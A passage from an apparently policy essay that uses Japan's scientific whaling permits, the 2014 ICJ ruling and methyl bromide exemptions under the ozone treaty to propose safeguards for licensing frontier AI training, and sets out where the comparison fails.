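The International Whaling Commission (IWC), the convention's governing body, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, effective from the 1985/86 season. Article VIII of the convention lets any government permit its citizens to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The IWC's Scientific Committee may comment on a proposed permit but can't refuse it.

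Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and started a research program in the Antarctic the following season. It issued the permits to a Japanese foundation, the Institute of Cetacean Research. The convention allows permit holders to sell the meat, and the proceeds helped to fund the research. Adding up the entries in the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches since 1986* gives these figures for the Antarctic:

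| Seasons | Program | Whales killed | Average per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987/88 to 2004/05 | JARPA | 6,816 | 379 |
| 2005/06 to 2013/14 | JARPA II | 3,912 | 435 |
| 2014/15 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2015/16 to 2018/19 | A new program | 1,337 | 334 |

Japan killed another 5,494 whales under permits in the North Pacific between 1994 and 2018, for a total of 17,559. The moratorium still reduced Japan's Antarctic catch. In each of its last two seasons of openly commercial whaling there, Japan took 1,941 whales, about five times the average under JARPA.

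### The 2014 judgment and Japan's response

Australia sued Japan in 2010, and in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's JARPA II permits were not for purposes of scientific research. The court asked whether the program involved research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The Japanese government's own opinion could not settle this, and its officials' private motives did not matter.

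The judges accepted that JARPA II broadly involved research, and that scientists can't get some kinds of data without killing whales. They objected to the program's scale. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly twice as many as before, plus 50 fin and 50 humpback whales, and gave little justification for the numbers. In one season it caught only 103 minke whales, and over seven seasons it caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan kept its targets even though it maintained that the smaller catch could produce meaningful results. The program had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the program's stated objectives.

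The Court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more under that program. The order did not affect the North Pacific hunt or rule out future permits for other programs (Payne 2014, *Australia v. Japan*). Japan skipped one Antarctic season and then began a new program with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In October 2015 it also withdrew disputes about marine life from the Court's jurisdiction, which made a second lawsuit much harder.

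In September 2018 the IWC voted down a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling, and in December Japan announced that it would leave the convention. According to the Fisheries Agency of Japan, the withdrawal took effect on June 30, 2019, and commercial whaling resumed the next month, but only in Japan's own waters. Hakai Magazine reports that Japan has since added fin whales to its commercial hunt, with a quota of 59 in the first year.

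An AI authority could borrow the Court's test for research exemptions. If a laboratory asked to train a frontier model for safety research that it could do equally well with a model a hundred times smaller, the scale would be unreasonable for the stated purpose. But the authority would have to apply the test before training began, because the whaling lawsuit took almost four years, during which Japan killed 795 whales in the Antarctic.

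### Six safeguards for AI licensing

The two treaties suggest six safeguards against the forms of weakening seen in the licensing of drugs, devices, aircraft and reactors.

| Safeguard | Weakening it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A licensor other than the applicant's own government | Orders to approve more; capture by a national industry | Slower decisions, and bargaining between governments |
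| Expiry and renewal | Getting used to warning signs; approvals that outlast their evidence | Repeated reviews, and uncertainty for users |
| Shrinking quotas | Growth in total risk through many small approvals | Refusal of some safe systems |
| Published reasons | Quiet acceptance of weaker evidence | Possible exposure of trade secrets and security flaws |
| Independent technical review | Applicants' employees checking their own product | A shortage of experts without industry ties |
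| A harder procedure for loosening than for tightening | Pressure from deadlines, competitors and politicians | Outdated limits that stay in force |

An outside licensor matters most when a government wants its own company to succeed. Most other countries gained nothing from approving fumigation in Canada, whereas Japan's government was licensing a whaling program it supported. Approvals close to a ban's limit could therefore require the consent of an international body, such as the one in the MIRI draft treaty. That body would need permanent staff who could decide within weeks, much faster than the ozone process. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information* says each round of that process took up to three years. Over three years, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 23-fold at the eight-month halving time used earlier.

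Methyl bromide exemptions expired after a year unless the treaty's members renewed them. Ending Canada's last exemption, for 2.85 tonnes, therefore required no proof of harm. An AI license could likewise lapse after a year unless the developer showed again that the system was safe, taking into account any incidents since the last review. Reviewers should apply the original standard each time, so that approvals don't drift away from it as they did with surgical mesh.

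The ozone treaty had no fixed schedule for reducing exemptions, but an AI law could include one. It might allow 20 training runs above a threshold in the first year and 15 percent fewer each year after that, leaving about nine after five years. Any emergency allowance should shrink too. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* let a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency simply by notifying the secretariat, with a review afterwards. By 2025 that allowance was seven times as large as the only remaining exemption.

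The judges could fault JARPA II partly because they could compare its published targets with its catches. An AI authority could publish the main claims and evidence behind each license, and explain any departure from earlier decisions. It could withhold details that would help attackers.

Technical review achieves little if the licensor can ignore it, as Japan could ignore the Scientific Committee. An AI licensor should at least have to answer the reviewers in writing before it approves something they advised against. The reviewers may also have interests of their own. Members of the methyl bromide committee publish declarations of interest, but critics have argued that links to the industry influenced some experts' views on alternatives. This would be a bigger problem in AI because so many of the experts work for developers.

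The methyl bromide committee needed the approval of the treaty's members to make its standard assumptions either stricter or looser. An AI authority could apply the asymmetric procedure suggested earlier for compute thresholds to all its standards. The whaling moratorium shows the benefit and the risk of making a ban hard to loosen. Changing it takes a three-quarters majority, which has kept it in place for four decades, but Japan left the whaling treaty when it could not get the votes. A country would lose more by leaving the Montreal Protocol, because members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. An AI treaty could restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way.

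### Where the comparison with AI fails

Methyl bromide had substitutes, so demand for permits shrank during the permit procedure. A company that wants a more capable model than its rivals has no such substitute, and its demand for licenses will probably grow as models become more valuable. Safeguards that held while demand was shrinking might therefore not hold for AI licenses.

The damage from methyl bromide also depends on how much is released, so if the members wrongly approved ten tonnes, they did limited harm and could approve less the following year. But a single wrongly approved AI system might cause a catastrophe before its license came up for renewal.

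Scientists can check countries' reports by measuring methyl bromide in the atmosphere. TEAP says that concentrations have largely stopped falling since 2019 and cites research that found roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of unexplained emissions, so some of the reported phase-out may not have happened. AI training leaves no comparable trace, so inspectors would have to track chips and data centers.

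Farmers used up the methyl bromide they bought, so they needed a new permit to get more. A trained model remains after its license expires, and anyone who has its parameters can copy them. Expiry would work better for computing time, which developers do use up. An authority could license a fixed amount of compute for one training run, much as the ozone treaty's members licensed tonnes of methyl bromide. It could also require the finished model to run only in monitored data centers, where operators could switch it off when the license lapsed. Switching it off there would not stop any copies that had already been stolen or published.
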